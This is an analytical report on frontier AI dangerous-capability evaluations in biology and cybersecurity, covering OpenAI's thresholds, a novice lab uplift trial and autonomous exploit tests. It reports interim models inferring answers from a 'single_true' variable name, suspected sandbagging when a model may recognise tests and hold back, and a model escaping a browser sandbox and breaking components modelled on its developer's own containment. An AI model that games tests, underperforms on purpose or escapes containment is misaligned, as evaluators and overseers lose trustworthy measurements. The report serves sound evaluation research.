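| Test | What the model predicts | Astra's best score | Indicative threshold |
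|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | How well variants of a viral shell used in gene therapy package their contents | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| SHP2 protein function | How small changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | How well existing coronavirus proteins let a harmless test particle into cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Which mutations will appear next in viruses that infect bacteria, and in DNA that evolves alongside them | 12.58 (lower is better) | 9.40 |

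The scores are on different scales. The AAV score is a rank correlation, where 1 means the model put all the variants in the right order and 0 means its order was unrelated to the true one. A simple method using a freely available protein model scores 0.288. The SHP2 score is roughly the share of variation in the measurements that the model's predictions account for. The coronavirus score combines several measures of accuracy.

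The co-evolution score measures error. The model assigns a probability to every possible mutation, and the score is higher when the model gave a low probability to the mutations that did appear. If OpenAI averages natural logarithms, as is usual, Astra's gap of 3.18 means it gave those mutations about one twenty-fourth of the probability the threshold requires.

OpenAI set the AAV cut-off with guidance from experts inside and outside the company. It describes each of the other three as difficult to set, and for those it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. For the co-evolution test, it also used a baseline calculated from mutations seen in other runs of the experiment. Unlike the High cut-offs, none of the four is based on people's scores on the same task. The experts had to judge at what score a model would become dangerous without having seen a model score that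 high. OpenAI describes the cut-offs as preliminary and expects to change them.

An error in the cut-off matters more when a model's score is close to it. Astra would have reached the coronavirus cut-off only if it had been lowered from 0.75 to 0.45, so the experts could have been very wrong without affecting the result. Astra failed the AAV test but would have passed with a cut-off of 0.5. It also showed no improvement on that test over GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 0.529.

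Refusals probably don't explain the low scores. OpenAI ran a helpful-only version of Astra on the three newer tests, and on SHP2 it scored 0.35, lower than the ordinary version's 0.40. This comparison doesn't show whether the model deliberately underperformed.

OpenAI argues from the SHP2 test that predicting the effects of small changes is a more constrained task than designing something new, so a model that predicts badly probably has limited ability to design. This is reasonable if design depends on the same skill. But an expert with a laboratory can test variants instead of predicting their effects, or use specialised software to predict them. For that expert, a low score shows that the model would save little trial and error, but the model might still help in choosing what to try.

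OpenAI acknowledges that the coronavirus test is less relevant to a threat than the design problem it represents, and that the co-evolution test has no direct relevance because its viruses infect only bacteria. This limitation is hard to avoid, since safer experiments tend to bear less resemblance to the threats that concern testers.

### What the retired tests measured

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking two questions of AI safety evaluations that students ask of published papers in biology journal clubs: what did the researchers actually measure, and what claims does that support? In one example, a paper finds less of a protein in treated cells and concludes that the treatment suppresses the protein's production. That conclusion could be wrong even if the measurement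 is accurate, because cells also end up with less of a protein if they break it down faster.

In September 2026, OpenAI retired two of its tests for the Critical threshold and explained their flaws. In one test, the model saw five very similar candidate proteins and had to identify which of them bind to a given target. Exactly one always did, but OpenAI did not tell the model this. Some interim versions of the model inferred it from a variable name in the test environment that included the phrase "single_true".

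That clue cuts the possible combinations of proteins from 31 to five. If only an exact answer earns credit, it raises the success rate of blind guessing from about 3% to 20%. OpenAI's indicative threshold was 30%, so a model could have got two thirds of the way there by reading the label and guessing.

Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. OpenAI's discussion of the test doesn't explain the zeros. Simple inability seems an unlikely explanation, because a model that named one protein at random every time would have been right in about a fifth of the cases.

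Other evidence also makes the zero look odd. On a different task, SecureBio found that two versions of Astra were the first models it had tested to generate "designable" proteins within the limits on time and computing. A designable protein is a structure that some real sequence should fold into. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described laboratory tests of proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2, a later model. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 candidates (10.9%) bound to their targets. Specialised models supplied the sequences and helped to choose which candidates to make, so GPT-6.2 was only partly responsible for the result. Designing a protein that binds is also a different task from identifying the one that binds among five near-copies. Both tasks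 could be labelled protein binding, and a reader who knew only the zero would have had a poor idea of what these models could contribute.

The other retired test asked for DNA sequences that certain proteins would bind strongly. Without making the sequences, OpenAI scored them with BPNet, a family of AI models that predict binding, and compared them with the output of a freely available design program. Astra's designs won 11.27% of the comparisons, below the 90% threshold. A high score would have shown only that BPNet predicted strong binding. OpenAI expected real biological skill to become harder to distinguish from imitation of BPNet's mistakes as models improved.

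The three new tests solve the BPNet problem by comparing predictions with the results of real experiments. They don't solve the more basic problem that a model may predict experiments badly and still be useful to the person planning them, or predict them well and not be useful.

### From one step to a whole pathway

Even if a benchmark measures each step perfectly, the same step score is compatible with an attack that usually fails and one that usually succeeds. Suppose a model completes each step of a ten-step pathway 90% of the time. Without retries, it would complete the whole pathway about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With one retry per step, a step fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so the model would complete the pathway about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰).

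| Success at each step | Ten steps, no retries | Ten steps, one retry at each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 6% |
| 80% | 11% | 66% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 98% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that all ten steps are necessary and equally hard, and that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. It also assumes that the attacker notices each failure, loses nothing important by it, and has the same 90% chance on the second attempt. Real attacks would violate most of these assumptions. A failed experiment may use up material that is hard to replace, and some failures go unnoticed until much later.

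The assumption about second attempts is particularly doubtful. Trying again helps a lot if a model fails at random, but a model that fails because it doesn't know something will probably fail in the same way again, and the figure stays near 35%. If half of all retries succeed, each step has a 95% chance of success and the whole pathway about 60%. An average score doesn't show how much retries would help, because a model can score 50% either by having an even chance on every question or by always getting the same half right.

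Assuming that steps are independent can also lead to an underestimate of the chance of completing a pathway. Suppose nine attackers in ten can complete every step with the model's help, and the tenth can complete none. Each step then has a success rate of 90%, and so does the whole pathway, even without retries. This is why the earlier four-step example used the chance of completing each step given success at the steps before it. Separate benchmarks don't supply those figures, so multiplying their scores is a mistake.

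OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes barriers along the chain that rely on similar arithmetic. Banning an account after a suspicious request may not make any single step harder, but it prevents retries. In the table, that moves an attacker at 90% from the right-hand column back to the middle one, provided that the attacker can't open another account.

### The disagreement over GPT-6.2 Astra

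OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and again classified it as High in biology. Its measured improvement over its predecessor varied by tester and test. Zvi Mowshowitz read OpenAI's system card as showing slightly lower scores on the High tests and slightly higher scores on the Critical ones. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, while SecureBio found gains in some areas and losses in others.

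SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes "rather than a distinct step change in biological capabilities". The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which supplies the questions for OpenAI's virology test, and about the same on a version that is harder to pass by shortcuts. Both scores were about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra's. The newer model also improved modestly on a test about human pathogens, but did worse on molecular biology and on World-Class Biology, a test of very specialised knowledge. On a task that involves evading the checks DNA suppliers run on orders, a helpful-only version scored 69.8%, compared with 72.8% for its predecessor.

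Differences of two or three points should be read with some caution. In October, according to Infobae, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on World-Class Biology from 61.6% to 59.2%, because the model had been able to search the web during the test and the comparison models had not. This set-up error changed the score by about as much as some of the differences between the two Astras.

SecureBio also leaves refused questions out of its scores, whereas OpenAI's adjusted scores count them as correct. The two methods can therefore give different results when comparing models that refuse at different rates, and refusal rates can change a great deal between versions. With OpenAI's separate content filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests in the DNA-screening task, although earlier pre-release models had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI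 supplied a version that refused every request.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Sequitur's test, in which the model had to modify three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and check the results. The project would take several weeks of real work. The model designed the experiment, operated the instruments, recovered from mistakes and interpreted the data, and nobody steered it once the run had begun. This test is much closer than any of the prediction tests to the Critical threshold's second condition, which is that a model does all the work itself. However, the simulation assumed a well-resourced, advanced facility, and simulated instruments may tolerate more mistakes than real ones.

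Sequitur's large improvements and OpenAI's nearly flat scores can both be right. In the arithmetic above, a rise from 90% to 95% at each step may be too small to distinguish from noise in a benchmark, but it raises the chance of completing a ten-step project from 35% to 60%. Better recovery from mistakes would have a similar effect without changing the step scores. Some evidence from outside biosecurity supports this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of scientific work done through a computer terminal. That is OpenAI's own figure, and the benchmark doesn't cover weapons, but the result suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra had improved more at carrying out scientific work than at the predictions in OpenAI's biology tests.

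Mowshowitz prefers the explanation that the model recognised the tests and held back, which would make the low scores unreliable. He doubts that GPT-6.2 Astra belongs at Critical in biology, but he is not confident about this. The simpler explanation for the conflicting results seems to be that the tests measure different abilities, although his could also be true.

OpenAI also tried ways of testing whether the model could come up with dangerous ideas. Two leading experts in pandemic science gave a helpful-only version short, open-ended prompts, as someone without specialised knowledge might. According to the passage Turner quotes, they judged the model weak at combining known biological concepts into new threats. This is useful evidence about how much the model could help a novice looking for ideas, but weaker evidence about how much it could help an expert develop an idea they already have.

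In Bio-Probe, another exploratory test, the model must predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so one result can shift the score by almost five percentage points if all count equally. In a third test, EUREKA-Bench, the model must invent new methods for prediction problems in biology. The methods are graded separately for accuracy and novelty.

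OpenAI has not yet set an indicative threshold for Sequitur's test, the one on which the model improved most. Without a threshold, no score on the test can count as a sign that the model has reached Critical, however large the improvement. OpenAI could set the threshold before it tests its next model. If it waits for the results, it will already know the model's score when it chooses the threshold.

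## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns what novices can do with a model's help, so a full test of it needs novices as participants. It also needs a control group of novices without the model, because someone who makes a virus with a chatbot's help might have managed it with only a textbook.

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers divide volunteers into two groups at random, so that talent and experience are unlikely to be concentrated in one of them. Both groups attempt the same harmless stand-in tasks. One group has AI models and the internet, and the other has only the internet, because an attacker without a model would still have that. The difference between their success rates is the uplift. The researchers also commit beforehand to the outcome that will decide the question. Otherwise, a team that measures twenty outcomes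 will on average find one that passes the usual significance test by chance.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a real biology laboratory. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025, with partial funding from the Frontier Model Forum. Earlier laboratory pilots had ten participants or fewer.

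The 153 participants had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models and was then randomly assigned to a group with access to models (77 people) or a group without (76 people). The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. For the second group, the researchers blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. This group therefore had roughly the resources a student had in 2021, the baseline in OpenAI's threshold.

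The tasks modelled reverse genetics, which means making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to use a pipette accurately, grow human cells, assemble two DNA molecules, produce a harmless virus and measure an amount of RNA. They worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory for 39 sessions of four hours each. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

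Hong and colleagues had fixed their outcome in advance as completion of all three core tasks: cells, DNA and virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). If models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the models about three times in four.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) | Rates assumed in planning |
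|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | – |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 53% and 58% |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 58.5% and 85.5% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 42% and 63% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | – |
| Three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 18.8% and 40.4% |

Most of the percentages for single tasks follow from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

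Cell culture provides the best evidence of uplift. People with models finished it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without. The difference in success rates is statistically significant but deserves some caution, because Hong and colleagues tested several secondary outcomes without correcting for their number, and leaving out people who stopped coming can upset the balance that random assignment created.

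Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. The steps aren't independent, so this is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses. Someone who does well early is counted again at every later step they reach, so a small early lead can appear at many steps. It is still reasonable to conclude that the models probably helped people get started and make some progress, even though no more of them finished than in the other group.

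### How much the null result rules out

The trial was much too small given how few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed if it existed. They assumed that models would raise completion from 18.8% to 40.4%, which requires about 75 people in each group. In a companion study, experts and skilled forecasters also expected more success than there was, predicting that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them.

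For a comparison of two success rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here a depends on how strict the significance test is, and b depends on the power. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, so a is 1.645. For 80% power, b is 0.842. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would have needed 6.18 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) ÷ 0.066², or about 250 people in each group. A two-sided test, which can also detect a decline, would have needed about 320.

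| Success rate without models | Success rate if models double it | People per group, one-sided test | People per group, two-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 250 | 320 |
| 12% | 24% | 124 | 157 |
| 18.8% | 37.6% | 68 | 86 |
| 30% | 60% | 31 | 40 |

The trial had enough participants to reliably detect a change in the success rate only if it roughly tripled, from 6.6% to about 20%. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

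The interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models cutting completion to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If three more people in the group with models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.38 instead of 0.79. A developer could not use this result to rule out a doubling, because the interval extends above 2.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI models would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.) The estimated probability that AI models help at all was 85.5%. They chose this method after seeing how few people had finished, so the result is weaker evidence than the outcome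 they had fixed in advance, but the method makes better use of the data from 153 people than a count of nine successes does.

Hong and colleagues take 2.6 as a likely ceiling on uplift for an average task. The ceiling for a whole attack could be higher, because gains on successive tasks multiply. If success at each of three tasks became 1.4 times as likely, given success at the earlier ones, success at the whole sequence would become 2.7 times as likely. The trial shows no sign of this. Its pooled estimate for the three core tasks together is 1.32, although the interval around that figure is also wide.

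These numbers don't establish whether the models of 2025 had crossed a threshold, because OpenAI requires "meaningful" help without saying how much that is. One could set a figure by estimating how much a given uplift would add to the risk of real harm. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. They evidently believed that much of the risk depends on things other than laboratory success. This trial's results would be somewhat reassuring to a developer that set its limit at a fivefold uplift, but not to one that set it at twofold.

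### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The trial also gives some evidence about OpenAI's hypothesis that practical laboratory skill is a main bottleneck for novices. Cell culture requires practical skills such as sterile technique and recognizing healthy cells, yet more than half of the people without models taught themselves to do it in eight weeks. DNA assembly, which begins with work that anyone can do on a computer, fell furthest below the planners' expectations.

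That computer work was to pick the right DNA pieces from a supplied set and choose a method for joining them. In the original count, 56 of the 77 people with models requested the right pieces, and only 12 went on to finish the task. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reported on a review of participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. SecureBio and RAND, an American policy research organisation, conducted the study jointly. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 29 people used both the right pieces and a method that could work, so the original count makes failures at the bench look more common than they were.

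So the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%) instead of 12 in 56 (21%). The wrong choices were partly caused by the models' answers. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, as saying that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Such errors are hard for a novice to notice. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

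Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. Sixty people in the group with models got as far as requesting materials. If newer models had helped all 60 choose correctly, and they had then succeeded at the same 41% rate, roughly 25 would have finished DNA assembly. That is 32% of the whole group, compared with 18% of the people without models. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better at lab work. Even with a difference this large, a trial of the same size would have had only about a 60% chance of detecting it.

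The novices in the trial got plenty of advice, but much of it was bad, so their failures don't show that advice is useless without hands-on skill. Participants' opinions of the models give some support to OpenAI's hypothesis. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos show the physical technique. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to find them less helpful, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

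### Trials of written plans

Most other trials ask participants to write a plan or answer questions, and these have tended to show larger effects as models have improved. In early 2024, OpenAI had 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students answer questions about creating a biological threat, half of them with a research version of GPT-4 that was less likely to refuse. The model raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by an average of 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. In a RAND study from the same month, small teams planned biological attacks with or without one of two models. Teams using one model wrote slightly better plans than teams without a model, and teams using the other wrote slightly worse ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. RAND's teams used public versions of the models and ran into refusals,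 so the result partly reflects the models' safeguards.

A trial reported sixteen months later found a much wider gap. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) describes giving people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with a version of the model without safeguards averaged 63%, and those with only the internet averaged 25%, a ratio of about 2.5. Each group had fewer than a dozen people. This result was part of the evidence Anthropic had when it applied stricter safeguards to the model as a precaution. The UK AI Security Institute also reported a large effect in 2025. Non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, according to CSIS.

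These figures aren't directly comparable with the 1.42 from the laboratory trial. The 4.7 is a ratio of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 10% of people succeed without a model, an odds ratio of 4.7 means that 34% succeed with one, which is 3.4 times as many. If 40% succeed without it, 76% succeed with it, which is fewer than twice as many. Anthropic's 2.5 is a ratio of average scores. A plan that scores 63% may lack an essential step, and it would then fail just as a plan that scores 25% would.

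Still, differences in units probably don't explain all of the gap between planning and laboratory work. A model can write nearly all of a plan for someone who only has to ask for it and copy it out. In a laboratory, the person has to do each step, notice when something has gone wrong and describe it well enough for the model to diagnose. A wrong ingredient in a written plan may lose a few marks, but in the laboratory it can waste a week and leave the novice with no idea what went wrong. Trials of written plans are therefore better evidence about access to knowledge than about the ability to make anything.

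Even in tasks done on a computer ("in silico"), people often get less out of a model than it can give. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered biology questions over two months, and 47 people who could program took on longer tasks. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on some tests, but the models did better alone. On questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, the Hindustan Times reports that novices with models averaged 28%, about half of what the latest models score without a person. A model's benchmark score is a poor guide to uplift if novices can't recognize a correct answer when the model gives them one.

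### Newer models and more determined people

By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, all three companies had released newer models. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models from 2026. Anthropic has run planning trials with one such model. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that, on a scale from 0 to 1, biologists with PhDs averaged 0.64 on written protocols with the model's help and 0.37 with only the internet. Graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable.

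In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors responds to the complaint about timing. He writes that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and releasing it, and that four new leading models came out while the trial was running. He therefore proposes trials about twice a year, each with several models, to show how far developers can trust the benchmarks they run on every model in between. This resembles the Frontier Model Forum's suggestion of periodic simulations, but he adds that the scheme makes sense only if the developer can still tighten its safeguards after a bad result. A company can do that with a model it runs on its own computers, but not with one that people have downloaded. He also wants companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they need them.

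The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. According to METR's post, two leading biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of people who can run them. At the same cost per person, a trial with 250 people in each group would cost about $6.2 million, a small sum for a large AI company, and probably less because most of the costs are fixed. A cheaper way to increase statistical power would be to give people more time or somewhat easier tasks, so that more of them finish. If 30% of the comparison group succeeded, 62 people would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate.

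Larger trials would still use a stand-in for the harmful task. Participants in this trial didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, or carry their own product from one core task to the next. The five people who completed the core tasks with only the internet therefore did not show that they could make a virus from start to finish. Leaving out those obstacles makes success more common in both groups, but it could lead the trial to either understate or overstate uplift. If models are good at finding suppliers or planning a long project, the trial didn't measure some of the help they give. If nearly everyone would fail to acquire the materials, with or without a model, then uplift on the laboratory tasks matters less than it seems to.

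The participants also differ from the people in most threat models. They averaged about 115 on a reasoning test with a population mean of 100, but they were paid by the hour, forbidden to study the subject at home and limited to 156 hours each. Four in ten people with models never uploaded a picture of their work, although a picture might have helped the model diagnose a problem. A determined group would have months, could practise in the evenings and would give the difficult parts to its most able member. If ten people each had an independent 6.6% chance of completing the core tasks, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 50%. METR's post acknowledges that trials may understate what models can do for real users, who could learn to use them better or build tools around them. It also says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, which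 seems right given how much uplift the planners had expected.

Trials are harder to run with experts, who are the concern at the Critical level. A trial in which experts try to make something new would need scarce volunteers, a way to measure success at a task nobody has done before, and much stricter oversight. METR's post recommends that researchers start piloting such studies now. Cybersecurity trials can more easily include people at different skill levels, because the participants need only computers. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial with 157 participants in several skill tiers, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of the participants had AI tools, and RAND reports limited evidence of uplift on at least some measures. The tools included o3 and GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced with models that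 can carry out much more of an attack without a person.

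## Complete cyberattacks carried out by models

A cyberattack is one of the few severe harms that a model can attempt in full without endangering anybody, provided that the test environment contains the attack. The attacker needs a computer but no physical materials, and testers can install the software that a bank or hospital uses on machines that aren't connected to either. In the kitchen example, this would be like building a copy of the kitchen and filling the bottle with water instead. The chair, shelf and cap are the same as at home, so the parent doesn't have to work out how a proxy relates to the real climb.

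Testers can also check whether an attack succeeds without asking anyone's opinion of a plan. In ExploitGym, a benchmark that OpenAI uses, the model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack on a separate machine and bring back a secret string created for that run. It gets no partial credit. On another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, however, OpenAI found that the public grading program could not reliably trace a model's result to the right flaw, so OpenAI had another AI agent audit the work.

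Choosing the target is harder, because breaking into a neglected computer is weak evidence that a model could break into a well-defended one. OpenAI's Critical threshold has two alternative conditions, both of which concern hardened targets. The exploit condition requires working attacks on many systems, and the whole-attack condition requires novel attacks carried out from start to finish.

### GPT-5.6 Sol finds flaws but doesn't finish

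In July 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, below Critical. The model was already near the maximum score on easier tests, with 96.7% on a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. To find out whether it might be Critical, OpenAI had it look for ways to attack widely used, hardened programs, including browsers. It had a large computing budget and could follow many lines of investigation at once. The testers treated a crash as only a lead, and required a reproducible attack and proof of what it achieved before they counted a finding as anything more.

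Sol kept this research going for days at a time. It found credible flaws and in some cases gained partial control of the program it was attacking. With one flaw it got further than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, which had only crashed the program. But it never produced a complete, working attack of critical severity on any of the programs in their standard configurations. OpenAI attributed this mainly to poor judgement. Sol was bad at deciding which leads deserved a long effort and at turning a crash into control.

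Sol's failure was fairly good evidence against a Critical rating, because people supervised and redirected the work over time, which is more help than the threshold allows. OpenAI then applied the result to two smaller models, Terra and Luna, because they had done worse on easier tests. The Frontier Model Forum describes this kind of relative capability assessment, and it seems safe enough here.

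### Twenty-five days in August

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, but published no scores. It paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and continued testing. It designated Astra Critical on 1 September.

The strongest evidence for the change comes from long laboratory experiments on real software. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the source code and working copies of each target, and common research tools. Astra had web access and could run up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that take on parts of the work. OpenAI's security experts monitored the experiments for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or influence the direction of the research.

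In the browser test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and, after 29 hours, had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, which keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. According to OpenAI, the finished attack ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

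In the operating-system test, Astra took less than 12 hours to build an attack that gives an ordinary user's account full control of the machine. An attacker would first need a way onto the machine. OpenAI's September announcement describes several flaws combined into one attack, while the system card published two days later describes an attack that used one of several flaws the model had found. Combining flaws would be more impressive, but either version is a complete attack of its type.

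These experiments tested whether Astra could get past what had stopped Sol. OpenAI explains that a human researcher working with a model usually suggests where to look and keeps it out of dead ends. Astra succeeded without any direction of this kind, while Sol had failed even with some. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI had retired the test it used for Sol and doesn't report how Sol would have done on the new one.

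A smaller test, Sandbox Bench, compares Astra and Sol directly. It has 22 targets modelled on components that OpenAI uses to contain its own models, and all but one of the flaws in these targets were previously unknown. Astra broke 10 targets and Sol broke one. OpenAI says that other barriers surround these components, so its security doesn't depend on them alone.

### What Irregular found

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber ability, also examined Astra before its release. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a large improvement that did not extend to the best-defended systems. The company's main test, FrontierCyber, uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the test's 226 challenges, and Sol solved 34.

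| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite (seven challenges) | 0 | 0 |
| Long attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks in evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra's successful attacks included one that could take over the server process of a widely used database, and a much less serious one that let a phone app alter text messages it only had permission to read. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

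The difficulty labels may not reliably show which challenges are hardest for a model. Irregular assigned them by predicting how hard each challenge would be, yet both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The seven Elite challenges are also too few to show that the true success rate at that level is close to zero. Scores also depend on the set of challenges. In July, according to OpenAI, Irregular found that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%), compared with 15% on the September set. The two models can therefore be compared only on the same set.

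Irregular's finding about hardened targets seems to contradict OpenAI's, and their browser results differ on whether the attack escaped the content sandbox. The attack that Irregular describes worked inside the browser's own process, with the sandbox switched off for the test, and Irregular notes that a real attacker would need a second flaw to escape it. OpenAI reports that Astra escaped the sandbox on the official release. Both findings can be true, since the test conditions differed. OpenAI gave Astra web access, whereas Irregular ran its tests without the public internet, and the time and computing power may have differed too.

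A verified success also outweighs a failure elsewhere, because a model that has done something once is able to do it. Outsiders cannot yet verify OpenAI's result, which weakens it as evidence. OpenAI has sensibly withheld the names of the products while their makers repair the flaws. Once the repairs are out, the makers could confirm what they received and how serious it was.

### "Many", "hardened" and "without human intervention"

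Of the threshold's three requirements, "without human intervention" has the best support. People chose the targets, supplied the software and set the goal, but any test requires that. The one possible exception is the browser test, where experts noticed that the copy they had supplied was missing protections and sent Astra back to work. They were probably correcting their own set-up more than the model's research, but a strict reader could still object that a person had to say the job was unfinished.

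The two products that OpenAI describes, a browser in its official release and an operating system in a hardened configuration, meet the "hardened" requirement. Neither result covers the industrial control systems or financial networks in OpenAI's catastrophic scenarios, where an attacker would have to get through several layers of defence and remain inside.

The public evidence covers many real systems but only a few hardened ones, so it may not meet the framework's requirement of "many" hardened systems. OpenAI reports two hardened targets and doesn't disclose how many others it tried or how Astra fared against them. Adding the ten Sandbox Bench targets and Irregular's phones and databases gives a larger number, but OpenAI doesn't rely on the Sandbox Bench targets as a complete defence, and Irregular rules out full hardening for the phones and databases. The evidence would be enough if "systems"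 meant individual computers, since a single browser runs on a vast number of them, but it's unclear from the framework which meaning applies.

OpenAI also words its conclusion more loosely than the threshold. The framework specifies hardened critical systems and no human intervention at all. In its announcement of 1 September, OpenAI writes instead of "well-protected systems" and of work done "without a person guiding each step". It also leaves out the framework's "all severity levels", although Irregular's text-message and database attacks suggest that Astra's range is wide.

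The Critical designation still looks right. Astra took less than two days on each of two difficult targets, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that these were unusually easy. Astra would be below Critical if it could do this to one browser and one operating system but not to the next few, which is possible but would be surprising. The evidence shows the central skill directly, while OpenAI inferred that the skill extends to other targets.

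### A perfect score from memory

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the public benchmarks in OpenAI's assessment, even at the lowest setting for how long it reasons. The benchmark contributed less to the assessment than this score suggests. It contains 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. All were already public, and the model receives a short description of each one and its fix.

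OpenAI suspects contamination, which means that a model was trained on the test material or something close to it. In one case, Astra could not build an attack from the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different flaw from the following year and used that to take control. Recalling known flaws is useful to an attacker because many computers run old software, but it inflates the score as a measure of whether a model can attack something new.

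OpenAI therefore built a replacement from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public in the summer of 2026, after Astra's training data ended. It reports that Astra took control far more often than Sol while writing much less text. Astra also discovered two previously unreported flaws and used them in its attacks. Those two are better evidence for the threshold than all 41 old ones, because Astra can't have memorised them.

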